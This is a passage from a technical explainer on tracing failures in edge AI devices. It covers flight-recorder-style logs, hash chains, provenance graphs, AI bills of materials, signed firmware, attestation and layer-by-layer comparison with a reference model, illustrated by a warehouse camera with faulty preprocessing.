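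Saving frames at random also doesn't depend on the model, but it rarely catches a short event. One random frame every ten minutes has a 0.5% chance of falling within the worker's three seconds under the gate. Random frames are more useful for testing an explanation against pictures that the camera handled correctly.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an *ethical black box* because they consider it irresponsible to deploy without one any social robot, meaning a robot that works directly with people. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that their project, RoboTIPS, built and tested versions for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO.

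Winfield and colleagues published Draft 0.1 of a specification for a robot data recorder in 2022 and asked for comments. This draft appears to be the latest, since the project's list, *publications and useful links*, includes no later one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The recorder stores one record about the robot and its maker, one about the contents of the log, and a fixed number of data records in a circular buffer.

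Each data record can contain each motor's commanded position and the position it actually reached. If the two differ, the fault is probably in the motor or its surroundings rather than in the robot's decision. Another field contains a code for the decision and, optionally, the reason for it. In the draft's example, a robot turns left and the reason is "obstacle detected". A neural network doesn't output a reason like this, but a developer could store the network's scores or a 49-byte heat map in a field reserved for the manufacturer.

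The suggested timing suits slow robots. Motor positions and short-range sensor readings go into the log every two seconds, camera frames every ten seconds or less often, and human commands whenever they occur. At one record every two seconds, Uber's car would have logged only two or three records in the 5.6 seconds before the crash in Tempe and missed most of the changes in classification. The example camera frame is 307,200 bytes, so a 1 MB log would hold three such frames.

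The draft also has gaps that make updates harder to trace. The robot's version number is optional, and no field identifies the software build or the model. The recorder has only one record about the robot, so after an update the log could contain old data under a new version number. A manufacturer can prevent this by adding the build identifier to every data record.

Records need sequence numbers as well as timestamps, as a mistake in the sample log shows. A human command stamped 08:40:27 appears between records stamped 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is probably a typing error, but in a real log an investigator would have to ask whether the clock had jumped or someone had inserted the record.

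RoboTIPS tested the approach in February 2024 by having volunteers act out an accident in a mock warehouse (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024, *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*). "Paul" wore a 6.2 kg powered frame that helps the wearer lift loads. He first scuffled with a colleague, who fell. Later, while Paul was working alone, a box fell on his face. Two investigators who had not seen the scenes interviewed everyone and then examined the log, which contained a set of 12 readings for every second.

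In the second accident, every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell. The investigators correctly concluded that the frame had lost power, a failure the organisers had planned. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed, which is why they also recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot has power and is working. Any edge device that logs only unusual events has the same problem, since an empty log may mean that nothing unusual happened or that the logger stopped.

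The log was less useful for investigating the scuffle. It showed no arm movement, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his colleague, but the investigators had little confidence in this finding because a minor fault had prevented the recorder from saving the muscle-sensor data. Even those data might not have made them much more confident, because the recorder measured only the elbows and took readings a second apart, and a shove can begin and end between two readings.

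Afterwards, the investigators said they should have looked at the log before the interviews so they could ask more specific questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. They found the muscle data hard to understand and asked for software that could plot or replay the log. One staged accident with two investigators cannot show how often a recorder would help, but it exposed faults in the recorder that a written specification would not have revealed.

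### How hash chains reveal edits

The ethical black box adds a checksum to each record, which detects accidental damage but not deliberate edits, because anyone who changes a record can calculate a new checksum. For example, the contractor could hide the error by lowering the brightness values in Tuesday's records and recalculating their checksums.

A hash chain makes this harder. A cryptographic hash function H turns any data into a fingerprint of, typically, 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. The device calculates the fingerprint of each record rᵢ together with the previous fingerprint:

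hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If the contractor changes record 500, h₅₀₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later fingerprint. But a contractor with access to the whole log can recalculate all of them. Schneier and Kelsey's solution from the 1990s, which *EmLog* (2017) summarises, adds a secret key that keeps changing. The device uses the current key Kᵢ to calculate an authentication code for hᵢ, which nobody can produce without the key. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

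Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

The function works in only one direction, so someone who breaks into the device on Thursday and finds the current key cannot work out Tuesday's key. A trusted verifier has a copy of the first key and can use it to recalculate every code.

*Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) criticises the scheme because the verifier has to derive all the keys in order and because managing keys on small devices is complicated. Deriving the keys is a minor problem in an investigation. A year of logging at ten records a second requires about 315 million keys, which a workstation calculating a million hashes a second would derive in just over five minutes. Storage is a greater difficulty, because adding a 32-byte code to every 32-byte record halves the history the device can hold from 52 minutes to 26. Adding one code per 100 records uses only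 1% of the space, but leaves up to ten seconds of recent records unprotected.

Even a perfect chain leaves several ways to mislead an investigator:

- The device can record something false, for example because a sensor is faulty. The chain then preserves the false value.
- After breaking in, an intruder can use the current key to write false records from that moment on.
- In a *truncation attack*, someone deletes the latest records, and the shorter chain still looks valid.
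- Someone can destroy the log or the device.
- Anyone who knows the first key can forge the entire log.

The last case matters most when the manufacturer is both the verifier and a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same objection to Amazon's cloud logs, whose integrity checks depend on trusting Amazon.

A partial solution is for the device to regularly send its latest fingerprint and record number to someone independent, such as an insurer. Together they take up about 36 bytes, which fits into a single LoRaWAN message. Nobody can then change or delete records up to that point unnoticed. *Accountability of Things* (2023) proposes a system in which the monitored device stores only one hash and a trusted party does most of the remaining work. If the device uses a circular buffer, it also has to keep the fingerprint of the last record it overwrote, because the remaining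 chain starts from there.

### Flash wear, battery life and privacy

Flash memory wears out because a device has to erase a block before rewriting it, and each erasure slightly damages the cells. Manufacturers commonly rate flash for 10,000 to 100,000 erasures. A circular buffer spreads the wear evenly, so it lasts for the time it takes to fill once multiplied by the rated number of erasures.

| Stored ten times a second in 1 MB | Life at 10,000 erasures | Life at 100,000 erasures |
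|---|---|---|
| Raw frame | 30 hours | 13 days |
| 0.41 KB record | 4 weeks | 9 months |
| 32-byte summary | 1 year | 10 years |

The camera therefore can't store every raw frame in flash. It can keep frames in RAM and copy them to flash only after a trigger, but 64 KB of RAM holds just seven frames, and a power cut erases them. Or it can save one frame every ten seconds, which extends the 30 hours to about four months. But a person under the gate for three seconds then has a 30% chance of being in a saved frame.

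Battery use also depends on how much data the device stores or sends. Suppose a flash chip draws 15 milliamps at 3 volts, takes 1 millisecond to write 256 bytes, and takes 50 milliseconds to erase 4,096 bytes. Storing a raw frame then uses about 6.7 millijoules, more than a forward pass of Zhang and colleagues' speech model. A 32-byte summary uses about 0.02 millijoules if the device collects several before writing them. Radio transmission usually takes much more energy per byte, so small daily reports are preferable to sending frames.

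The risk to privacy is harder to calculate. A log can undo the privacy advantage of edge AI. The ethical black box, for example, can store camera frames, sound clips and what people said to the robot. Summaries reveal less, but they can still be sensitive. The warehouse records show when someone passed the gate, and a heart monitor's output is medical information even without the raw signal.

Short retention limits the harm, since a frame in an 11-second buffer disappears unless a trigger saves it. Deleting a saved frame later, for example at a worker's request, would break an ordinary hash chain. The device can avoid this by chaining each frame's fingerprint instead of the frame itself. It can then delete the frame and keep the 32-byte fingerprint, so the rest of the log remains verifiable.

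Where the law doesn't set a retention period, the operator should base it on how long failures usually go unnoticed. Staff notice within seconds that a gate has closed on someone. If a wrist-worn monitor misses an irregular heartbeat, weeks may pass before a doctor finds the problem, and a log that keeps only the last 52 minutes would have no record of the failure by then.

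## What should be recorded about a model's origin, data and versions?

The four-byte build identifier in each line of the camera's log is useful only if someone can look it up in the provenance record. The maker keeps this record on a server and should share it with the operator. The camera has no room for the record and doesn't need it.

The record has to cover months of work by people who may never have met. Researchers usually store provenance as a graph, because a folder of named and dated files would not show which files went into which build.

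### A graph of things, activities and people

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a standard for such graphs, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic kinds of node:

- An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a model file.
- An activity is something that happened over a period of time, such as a training run.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program that was responsible.

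Labelled arrows connect the nodes. A "used" arrow leads from an activity to its inputs, "wasGeneratedBy" from a thing to the activity that produced it, and "wasAssociatedWith" from an activity to an agent. The arrows therefore point from a result back to its origins.

*DLProv* (Pina et al., 2025) compares provenance graphs with ordinary log files of development work. A log file is easier to write, but the reader has to work out how its lines are connected, for example by sorting them by time. Suppose a developer saved one checkpoint (a copy of the weights during training) at 14:00 and another at 14:05, then started the converter at 14:10. The log may not show which checkpoint the converter read. A provenance graph records this with a "used" arrow from the conversion to the checkpoint it read.

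The graph for the warehouse camera's build 1.4 has five activities. Each row of this table is one activity with its arrows.

| Activity | What it used | What it generated | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting photographs | COCO photographs and labels, selection script | Dataset version 7 | Data engineer |
| Training run 112 | Dataset version 7, training code and settings | Checkpoint 38 | Model developer |
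| Conversion | Checkpoint 38, 200 calibration pictures, converter | 8-bit model file | Model developer |
| Firmware build | 8-bit model file, preprocessing file, runtime, compiler | Firmware 1.4 | Contractor, on the maker's behalf |
| Installation | Firmware 1.4, settings for this site | State of camera 0417 since Tuesday, 02:10 | Maker's update service |

To find out what is inside the camera, an engineer starts at the bottom and follows the arrows up. Firmware 1.3 has its own build activity, with arrows to the same model file, runtime and compiler but an older preprocessing file. A database query for inputs that the two builds do not share returns only the two versions of the preprocessing file.

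The developer can also follow the graph's arrows backwards. If one calibration picture turns out to be badly overexposed, the developer can start from the set of pictures that contains it and find every model, firmware version and camera that depends on that set.

### A specimen record

The next table shows what the record for build 1.4 might contain, with invented values. A kernel here is the routine that computes one type of layer.

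| Field | Value | Fault it would help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Build identifier | 5e1b90c7 | None by itself, but it connects the log to this record |
| Training data | Version 7, 41,200 photographs, a hash for each file | Missing cases, such as dark winter coats |
| Labels | From COCO, 3% rechecked in March | Wrong or inconsistent labels |
| Training run | Run 112, code version a91f, random seed 3 | An unintended change to the training code |
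| Checkpoint | Number 38, hash 77d0… | Conversion of the wrong checkpoint |
| Converter | Version 2.1, 8-bit integers, one scale per output channel | Errors that arose in conversion |
| Calibration data | 200 daytime frames from a test site, a hash for each | Clipped or coarse values, for example at night |
| Input scale | S = 1/128, Z = 0 | Pixels in the wrong range |
| Preprocessing | File hash 21aa…, greyscale, 96 × 96 pixels, output from −1 to 1, changed on Monday by the contractor | Wrong range, cropping or resizing |
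| Runtime and kernels | Runtime version 4f2e, Arm kernels version 6.0 | A faulty or slow routine |
| Compiler | Version 13.2, optimisation level 3 | Different behaviour from identical source code |
| Device settings | Threshold 0.5, automatic exposure, no rotation | A changed threshold, or a camera that someone mounted sideways |
| Hardware | Board revision C, camera module from batch 88 | A replacement part that processes images differently |
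| Installation | Camera 0417, Tuesday, 02:10 | A fault that arrived with an update |
| Reference test | An all-black frame reaches the model as −128 everywhere, and test frame 5 scores 0.93 | Any difference between the device and the developer's model |

The reference test would expose the contractor's error. A black pixel should have the value −1, which becomes −1 ÷ (1/128) = −128. The new preprocessing file outputs 0 instead, which stays 0 after the same division and represents mid-grey. The preprocessing row also misdescribes this file's output, because the contractor copied "from −1 to 1" from build 1.3.

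The record takes up a few kilobytes if the hashes of the photographs are in a separate file. The model is small enough that the maker can also keep most of the related files. The checkpoint is about 1.2 MB at four bytes per weight, the calibration frames take up 1.8 MB, and the firmware is at most 1 MB. Only the training photographs need much space.

### Details that get lost on the way to the device

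Preprocessing is probably the easiest detail to lose. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025) observe in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* that developers often prepare data through many improvised steps and cannot reconstruct them later. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) add in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* that popular tracking tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases record dataset versions and training settings but were not designed to record preprocessing steps. For edge devices, the preprocessing also usually exists twice, once in the training program and once in the firmware, and a tool that monitors the training program can record only the training version.

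After conversion, the model file contains the scales and zero-points computed from the calibration pictures, but not the pictures themselves. If a layer has a scale of 0.2, nobody can tell from that number which picture made it that large. The code that selects the pictures may take the first 200 files in a folder, so adding a file later can change the selection. The record therefore needs a hash of each picture, not just the folder's name.

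The choice of kernel routines can affect a model's speed and outputs, even when it is only a single option in the build settings. The kernel version can be lost when the compiler merges these routines into the firmware. Unless the developer stores a version number there, an engineer who has only the finished file may have to compare machine code to find out which kernels it contains.

Device settings can change after delivery. The detection threshold may be in a separate area of flash, where an installer can raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 without altering the firmware. Two cameras with identical firmware then behave differently, because only the one still set to 0.5 reports a person who scores 0.6. The maker's record still contains the old threshold, so the camera can keep its own short journal of changes, with the time, the setting, the old and new values, and the account that made the change.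 At 16 bytes per entry, a hundred changes take up 1.6 KB.

A maker can test whether its record is complete by using it to repeat the work. Vonderhaar and colleagues saved the data, preprocessing steps and resulting formula of a simple linear regression, then followed the steps in Microsoft Excel and got the same formula. For firmware, an engineer who was not involved in the original build can rebuild it on a clean computer, using only the record and the files it lists, and compare the hashes. If they match, the record includes everything that affects the firmware. Harmless differences, such as a build date inside the file, can also cause a mismatch, so the developer has to remove them first.

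Training is harder to repeat exactly because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different rounding errors. The maker should keep the checkpoint rather than rely on retraining the model.

### Model cards, datasheets and live cards

Developers already document models in several forms. The most common is the model card, a short document about a model's intended uses and its test results under various conditions. A datasheet documents a dataset, including how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data.

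Both can reveal that an operator is using a model for something its developer never tested, such as detecting people at night. But a card describes the model, so it can't show what changed between builds 1.3 and 1.4 of the camera, which contain the same model. Developers also write most of the card by hand. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls such cards self-declared statements, because nobody else has verified them.

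Patra, a system for research projects that run models in the field, keeps model cards up to date during use. Plale, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure*, distinguish four states of a model:

1. the program object that the developer trains
2. the serialized object, a saved file that others can copy
3. the model image, which packages the file with the software that runs it
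4. the execution instance, one running copy at a particular time and place

One trained model can have many saved files, and one software image can run on many devices. An ordinary model card describes the trained model rather than the running copy that fails. Patra links the two in a graph with nodes for the model card, the model, the edge server and each deployment. A program on every edge server continuously reports predictions, response times, accuracy and processor load. Accuracy can be measured only where the correct answers are available for comparison, which is rarely the case for a camera above a gate.

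*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and concluded that existing mechanisms rarely link signals from running systems to the model's history. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions.

Patra would still need changes before it could help with the warehouse failure. It identifies a model by author, name and version, so both of the camera's builds would share a card, and the engineer could tell them apart only if the deployment node included the firmware version. The edge server also sends the model identifier it received at launch, so if someone entered the wrong one, all the data would go to the wrong card. A hash of the loaded file would prevent this.

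The hardware requirements are a bigger obstacle. Patra's edge servers are machines such as the Raspberry Pi and Nvidia's Jetson boards, and a frequently used model's card can grow to gigabytes. A microcontroller could use Patra only indirectly, by sending its build identifier and daily counts to a gateway that forwards them.

### Tools that record provenance automatically

Padovani and colleagues' library, yProv4ML, lets a developer record a training run by adding a few commands to the program. One starts the record, others register datasets and settings, and a final one saves the record to a file as a graph in a PROV format. The library sorts its data into artifacts (files such as checkpoints), parameters (values that stay fixed, such as the learning rate) and metrics (values that change during training, such as the error or the power consumption). Padovani and colleagues also plan to save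 every console command and its output, which would help recover improvised steps.

DLProv, the suite by Pina et al., covers data preparation, training and evaluation. It exports a PROV graph that can be deployed with the model, and Pina et al. say they found no earlier tool that could do this. Their example is a model that predicts people's income from census data. If one prediction looks wrong, an analyst can trace it to how the program converted that person's education into a number. A tool that stores each step as a separate list of properties may lose this connection.

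Recording provenance takes little time. In Pina et al.'s tests, which included networks for handwritten digits and small photographs, DLProv increased running time by at most 1.4%, or about eight minutes for a ten-hour training run. Padovani and colleagues describe the overhead of yProv4ML as minimal. The computer that trains the model does this extra work, so it doesn't slow down the edge device.

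These tools focus on training, but the camera's fault arose during the firmware build on a contractor's computer. To cover the whole chain, the maker must also record the conversion and the build as activities and require its contractors to do the same.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a product's software components. Security staff use it to check whether a newly discovered weakness affects the product. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets.

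The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that both are formal standards, CycloneDX as ECMA-424 and SPDX as ISO/IEC 5962. The ISO standard dates from 2021, before SPDX added its fields for AI. A CycloneDX file lists a model as a component with its licence, documentation and references. In both formats, the core of the file is a list of components and how they depend on each other, with optional parts for the steps that produced a component.

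Software can generate these files automatically, but only from information that already exists. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page on the sharing site Hugging Face, including its model card. If the developer never mentioned the calibration data there, the tool cannot list it.

Two government documents from 2026 set out what such lists should contain. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published voluntary minimum elements for AI on 12 May. The 50 elements fall into seven groups: the list itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. They cover some parts of the camera's record better than others.

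| Part of the camera's record | Closest G7 element | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset hash, provenance, statistical properties and others | Little |
| Checkpoint and converted model | Model hash value | Which of the two files the hash belongs to |
| Conversion and quantization | None | Converter version, options and scales |
| Calibration data | None, though the maker could list them as a dataset | The pictures that determined the scales |
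| Preprocessing | An example under input and output properties | The hash of the code on the device |
| Runtime and kernels | Infrastructure software | The routines that this build used |
| Device settings | None | The threshold at the time of the failure |
| Hardware | Link to an existing hardware bill of materials | Everything, if there is no such list |

The gaps probably exist because the group was thinking mainly of language models. Its example of preprocessing is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for a language model, and several of its other examples also concern language models. A maker of edge devices could follow all 50 elements and still omit three of the four details that most easily get lost, and describe the fourth only vaguely.

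The second document is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published with 17 partners on 29 July. It applies to all software. CISA added no fields specific to AI and referred readers to the G7 elements, as Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) reports. Several of its general rules would help an investigator:

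- Every new version or update should have its own SBOM, so builds 1.3 and 1.4 would each have one.
- If information is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or withheld.
- The author should state whether the SBOM describes the software before, during or after the build. A list based on source code may not match what the compiler put into the firmware.

But CISA lets SBOM authors leave out files that contain no code, which would include calibration pictures. It also counts a maker's own software as a component only if it is an independent unit that someone can track, so a single preprocessing file may not qualify. The SBOMs for builds 1.3 and 1.4 could then be identical except for their firmware hashes, and the engineer would know that something had changed but not what it was.

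### Tying the record to the device

Even a complete record is of little use if it doesn't match the software on the camera. The simplest check is to copy the firmware from the camera, compute its hash and compare that with the hash in the record. Many chips block copying to protect the maker's code, so cameras with those chips have to compute the hash themselves. Separate hashes for the model, the whole firmware and the settings show the engineer which of them differs.

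A hash cannot show where a file came from. The 8-bit model and checkpoint 38 have different hashes, so someone has to record the conversion that links them. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, an industry group that mainly works on tracing the origin of photographs and videos, describes a way to do this. Each file has a signed manifest containing its hash and a list of "ingredients", which have their own hashes. A model trained further on new data has the original model and the new dataset as ingredients. The camera's 8-bit model would likewise list checkpoint 38 and the calibration pictures.

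The signature on a manifest protects it from undetected changes. Software creates the signature from the manifest's hash and a private key that the maker keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a specification and free software for signing models. The software computes a hash for every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. It stores the signed list separately so that the model stays unchanged. Converting the model creates a new file that this signature doesn't cover, so the developer should check the signature just before conversion and then sign the new file.

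Signatures also protect the update itself. SUIT, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has designed an update manifest that is small enough for microcontrollers. When an update arrives, the device goes through these steps:

1. It checks the manifest's signature with a public key that the maker stored in the device.
2. It checks that the update is for this maker and type of device.
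3. It compares the manifest's sequence number with that of the installed version and rejects an older one.
4. It downloads the firmware, computes the hash and compares it with the hash in the manifest.
5. It installs the firmware and restarts.

The sequence number stops an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known weakness, but it also stops the warehouse staff from returning to build 1.3 on their own. To allow the return, the maker has to sign a new manifest with a higher number that points to the old firmware. The maker should prepare such manifests in advance, because an operator may need one within hours.

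Remote attestation lets an operator check what a device is running without visiting it. Before the firmware starts, a small program that nobody can change computes the firmware's hash. The operator's server sends the device a random number, and a protected part of the chip signs the hash and the number with a key that never leaves the chip. The server compares the hash with the provenance record. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old answer. With a common type of signature, the answer is a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature, which could fit into a single LoRaWAN message.

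Attestation shows only what the camera loaded when it last started, so an attestation on Friday doesn't prove what was running when the gate closed on the worker on Thursday. Regular attestations, together with the build identifier in the log, would fill that gap. Attestation also covers only what the start-up program hashed, which may not include the settings, and it cannot detect changes an attacker makes to the program in memory after start-up. The cheapest microcontrollers have no protected place to store the key.

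### What does a signature prove?

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. If someone stole the key, the signer may not be the maker.

Build 1.4 would pass every one of these checks even though it turns black into mid-grey. The maker signed it, its sequence number is higher than that of build 1.3, its hash matches, and the camera attests to running it. Similarly, a signature on the training data shows that the photographs are unchanged, but not that they include people in dark coats.

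The documentation can also be false. The maker's signature on the record for build 1.4 covers the contractor's description of the pixel range, and the signature is valid even though the description is wrong. C2PA's guidance contains a similar mistake. It describes a type of model made up of an XML file and a binary file, but its sample manifest labels the XML file as binary data and the binary file as XML. Anyone could sign that manifest without correcting the labels. According to Help Net Security, CISA notes that fully verifying an SBOM's accuracy goes beyond the agency's minimum elements.

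Vandendriessche and colleagues try to make a model record's contents more trustworthy by having a neutral platform, AIBoMGen, train the model. The developer supplies the data, an untrained model and the settings but cannot run any other code. The platform also computes the hashes itself and signs a CycloneDX bill of materials. In their tests, it reliably detected later changes to the files, and they describe the extra running time as negligible. Because of the restriction on code, the prototype accepts only certain TensorFlow programs for classification and regression. It also covers only training.

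Other systems rely on protected hardware. Atlas uses a secure area of Intel processors to record training, and AICert uses a security chip that measures what software a computer started. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that this ties developers to particular hardware, and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such secure areas.

A maker could apply the same idea to the firmware build by requiring contractors to submit their source code to a server that compiles, hashes and signs it. The record would then correctly list the files that went into build 1.4, but it would still contain the false description of the pixel range, copied by the server. The server would have to run the code to find that error. If it passed an all-black frame through the new preprocessing file, it would get 0 where the reference test requires −128, and it could refuse to sign the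 firmware.

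## Is the fault in the model, the deployment or the sensor?

*Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) reports that M5, a network that classifies city sounds, got 84.5% of its test recordings right before conversion and 81.1% right on a Raspberry Pi. The paper lists numerical precision, different implementations of the network's operations, and different preprocessing or runtime settings as possible causes. The two accuracy figures can't show which of these caused the 3.4-point drop, because each would lower the second figure in the same way.

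An engineer can separate the causes by feeding the same recording to the device and to a *reference pipeline*, a trusted version of the same steps. This is usually the original model and training code on a workstation. The engineer compares the two outputs after each step until they differ. At the warehouse, they would already differ after preprocessing, so the engineer would not have to look at the model.

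### How ML-EXray finds the first difference

ML-EXray, the debugging tool by Qiu and colleagues, automates most of this comparison:

1. The developer adds a few lines to the app, which then saves the model's inputs and outputs and the result of any preprocessing function the developer selects.
2. The tool replays the same data through the reference pipeline and saves the same items.
3. It compares the accuracy of the two. If the device does worse, the tool records the output of every layer on both sides and calculates how far they differ.
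4. It runs assertions, short tests that each check for one suspected mistake.

Suppose a layer has n output values, dᵢ on the device and rᵢ in the reference. Its normalised error is

E = √( Σ (dᵢ − rᵢ)² / n ) / (max r − min r)

Dividing by the range makes layers comparable, since an error of 1 is trivial if a layer's values run from 0 to 400 but serious if they run from 0 to 2. If the reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 4 and the device produces 0.1, 0.9, 2.1 and 3.9, E is 0.1 ÷ 4, or 2.5%, which could be ordinary rounding. If the device produces four zeros, E is 57%. Quantized layers rarely match the original exactly, so the engineer looks for the first sudden jump in E. Later layers often differ too, because they process the faulty layer's output.

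An assertion tests a guess about the cause. For example, if the two preprocessed pictures differ, the tool can swap red and blue in the device's picture and compare again. A match means the app supplies the colours in the wrong order. For the warehouse camera, the engineer could write an assertion that doubles every pixel value and subtracts 1. This converts values between 0 and 1 to values between −1 and 1, so the pictures would match, revealing the contractor's mistake.

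Ordinary logging takes up to 3 milliseconds and 0.41 KB per frame, but a full layer log of an 8-bit model was 44 to 177 MB and took 14 to 70 seconds to produce on a phone. To get such a log from a microcontroller, an engineer would have to connect the board to a workstation and read out one layer at a time.

The method also depends on a correct reference. App developers often have to write their own, and if they misunderstand the pixel range, they may make the same mistake in both pipelines, which the comparison would not reveal. Qiu and colleagues therefore wrote reference pipelines for widely used models, but a maker that trains its own model has to supply one. At the warehouse, build 1.3 could serve as a reference for preprocessing because it worked.

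### What preprocessing mistakes cost

Qiu and colleagues introduced one mistake at a time into image classifiers on a phone and measured the loss.

| Mistake | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Different resizing method | 1 to 3% |
| Colour channels in the wrong order | 7 to 19% |
| Pixels on the wrong scale | Up to 20% |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | 21 to 39% |

The resizing error is the easiest to overlook. If the training code averages all the pixels in an area and the app interpolates between a few of them, both pictures look normal, but the app's version contains jagged artefacts that were absent from the training images.

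The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. For two object detectors, wrong colours or scaling lowered the usual accuracy measure by at most 4%, and wrong resizing lowered it by only 0.1%. Lower-case input greatly changed one text model's internal values but did not change its accuracy on film reviews. The first difference between two pipelines may therefore be harmless. To show that it caused the failure, the engineer has to correct it and check that the device now gives the right answer.

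### Two MobileNets that got nothing right

Some quantized models in the same tests had 0% accuracy. To find out why, Qiu and colleagues ran each 8-bit model with two sets of kernels. The optimised kernels are the fast routines that products use. The reference kernels do the same calculations in simple loops and are far too slow for a product. On a Pixel 4 phone, one pass of MobileNetV2 took 21.7 seconds with the reference kernels and 0.1 seconds with the optimised ones.

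MobileNetV2 worked with the reference kernels but failed with the optimised ones. The optimised kernels made its normalised error jump at the second layer, a depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. The error stayed below 10% in every layer with the reference kernels. The model file was therefore sound, and the fault was in the optimised kernel for depthwise convolution.

MobileNetV3 failed with both sets of kernels. Even with the reference kernels, the error peaked at layers 33, 44, 57 and others, all of them average-pooling layers. Comparison with the full-precision model exposed this fault. Comparing the two 8-bit versions with each other would probably have missed it, because both had it. The peaks identified the type of layer, but someone still had to find the bug in the code.

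Qiu and colleagues reported both problems to the TensorFlow developers, who planned to fix them. More recent tests suggest that the total failure is gone. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted MobileNetV3 to 8 bits with LiteRT, and its accuracy fell by only 2.8 points. However, Rane ran the model on a PC processor, so the routines for phones could behave differently.

Others have since adopted the method. *AIPC* (2026), which uses AI agents to prepare models for devices, calls for automatic comparison with reference outputs to catch all-zero results, invalid numbers, values in the wrong order and drift after quantization.

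### Changes that accuracy does not show

ML-EXray examines individual layers only after overall accuracy has dropped. Rane's experiment shows that this can miss problems. He converted four image classifiers and a text model with four common tools and compared every answer with the original model's. All 34 strict full-precision conversions matched the original answer for every input. Qiu and colleagues had found losses of 1 to 2% from conversion alone, but they tested older software on phones, whereas Rane gave every version the same preprocessed input.

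The 8-bit versions agreed less often with the originals. ONNX Runtime's version of ResNet-50, a large image classifier, was only 0.15 points less accurate than the original but gave a different answer for 4.07% of the 7,854 test pictures. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so the changes nearly cancelled out. In the remaining 100 or so cases, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

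Two ResNet-50 builds that differed only in their 256 calibration images disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. An engineer who reconverts a model with new calibration images and sees one failure disappear may therefore not have fixed anything, since the model could now fail on other images instead.

Where quantization preserved accuracy, the answers that changed were mostly those where the original model gave its top two choices similar probabilities. For one image of a dog, the original ResNet-50 gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, and LiteRT's 8-bit version reversed the order. Often no single layer is at fault for such a change. Rane restored one type of operation at a time to full precision in ONNX Runtime's image models, and no type repaired more than 61% of the changed answers. Changing only the calibration pictures repaired up to 46%.

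To find such changes before release, Rane recommends testing the 200 training pictures on which the original model's two highest probabilities are closest. Testing these pictures detected all 40 image-model versions that changed at least 0.5% of answers and raised no false alarms on the 27 exact conversions. Testing 200 random pictures detected 95% of the 40. The maker of the warehouse camera could run 200 frames chosen by Rane's method on a test board before every release.

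### What if the original model is missing?

An investigator outside the company may have only the deployed model and no reference to compare it with. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tested whether an AI agent could diagnose faults in this situation. They planted errors such as inverted pictures, flipped filters and box coordinates in the wrong order. The agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, received the weights and some pictures and could run the model 50 times, with a batch of pictures each time. In most rounds it did not know whether there was a fault.

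The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models by editing their weights and left all 21 sound models unchanged. It succeeded in 115 of 124 cases after a correct diagnosis and in none after a wrong one. On segmentation and detection models, the agent repaired 33 of 48, while a conventional script written afterwards with knowledge of the fault types repaired 30. On five fault types that the script did not cover, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. An agent is therefore most useful when the type of fault is not known in advance.

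The agent still needed reference values for comparison. Many convolutional networks contain normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of the values they received in training. If the current values are very different, something before that layer has changed. On a network without such statistics, the agent reported no fault even when faults had lowered accuracy by one to three points, until Li and colleagues supplied reference statistics.

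Converters for edge devices usually merge a model's normalisation layers into neighbouring weights, which removes the statistics stored in those layers. A maker can save each layer's normal average and spread in the provenance record before conversion. *EPSILON* (2025) uses a similar idea to detect hardware faults during operation. It computes a statistical signature for each layer of a fault-free network in advance and treats deviations from it as signs of a fault.

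Li and colleagues tested full-size public networks rather than 8-bit builds for microcontrollers. They recommend comparing with the original model when it is available, instead of using an agent or a script.

### When cameras produce different pictures

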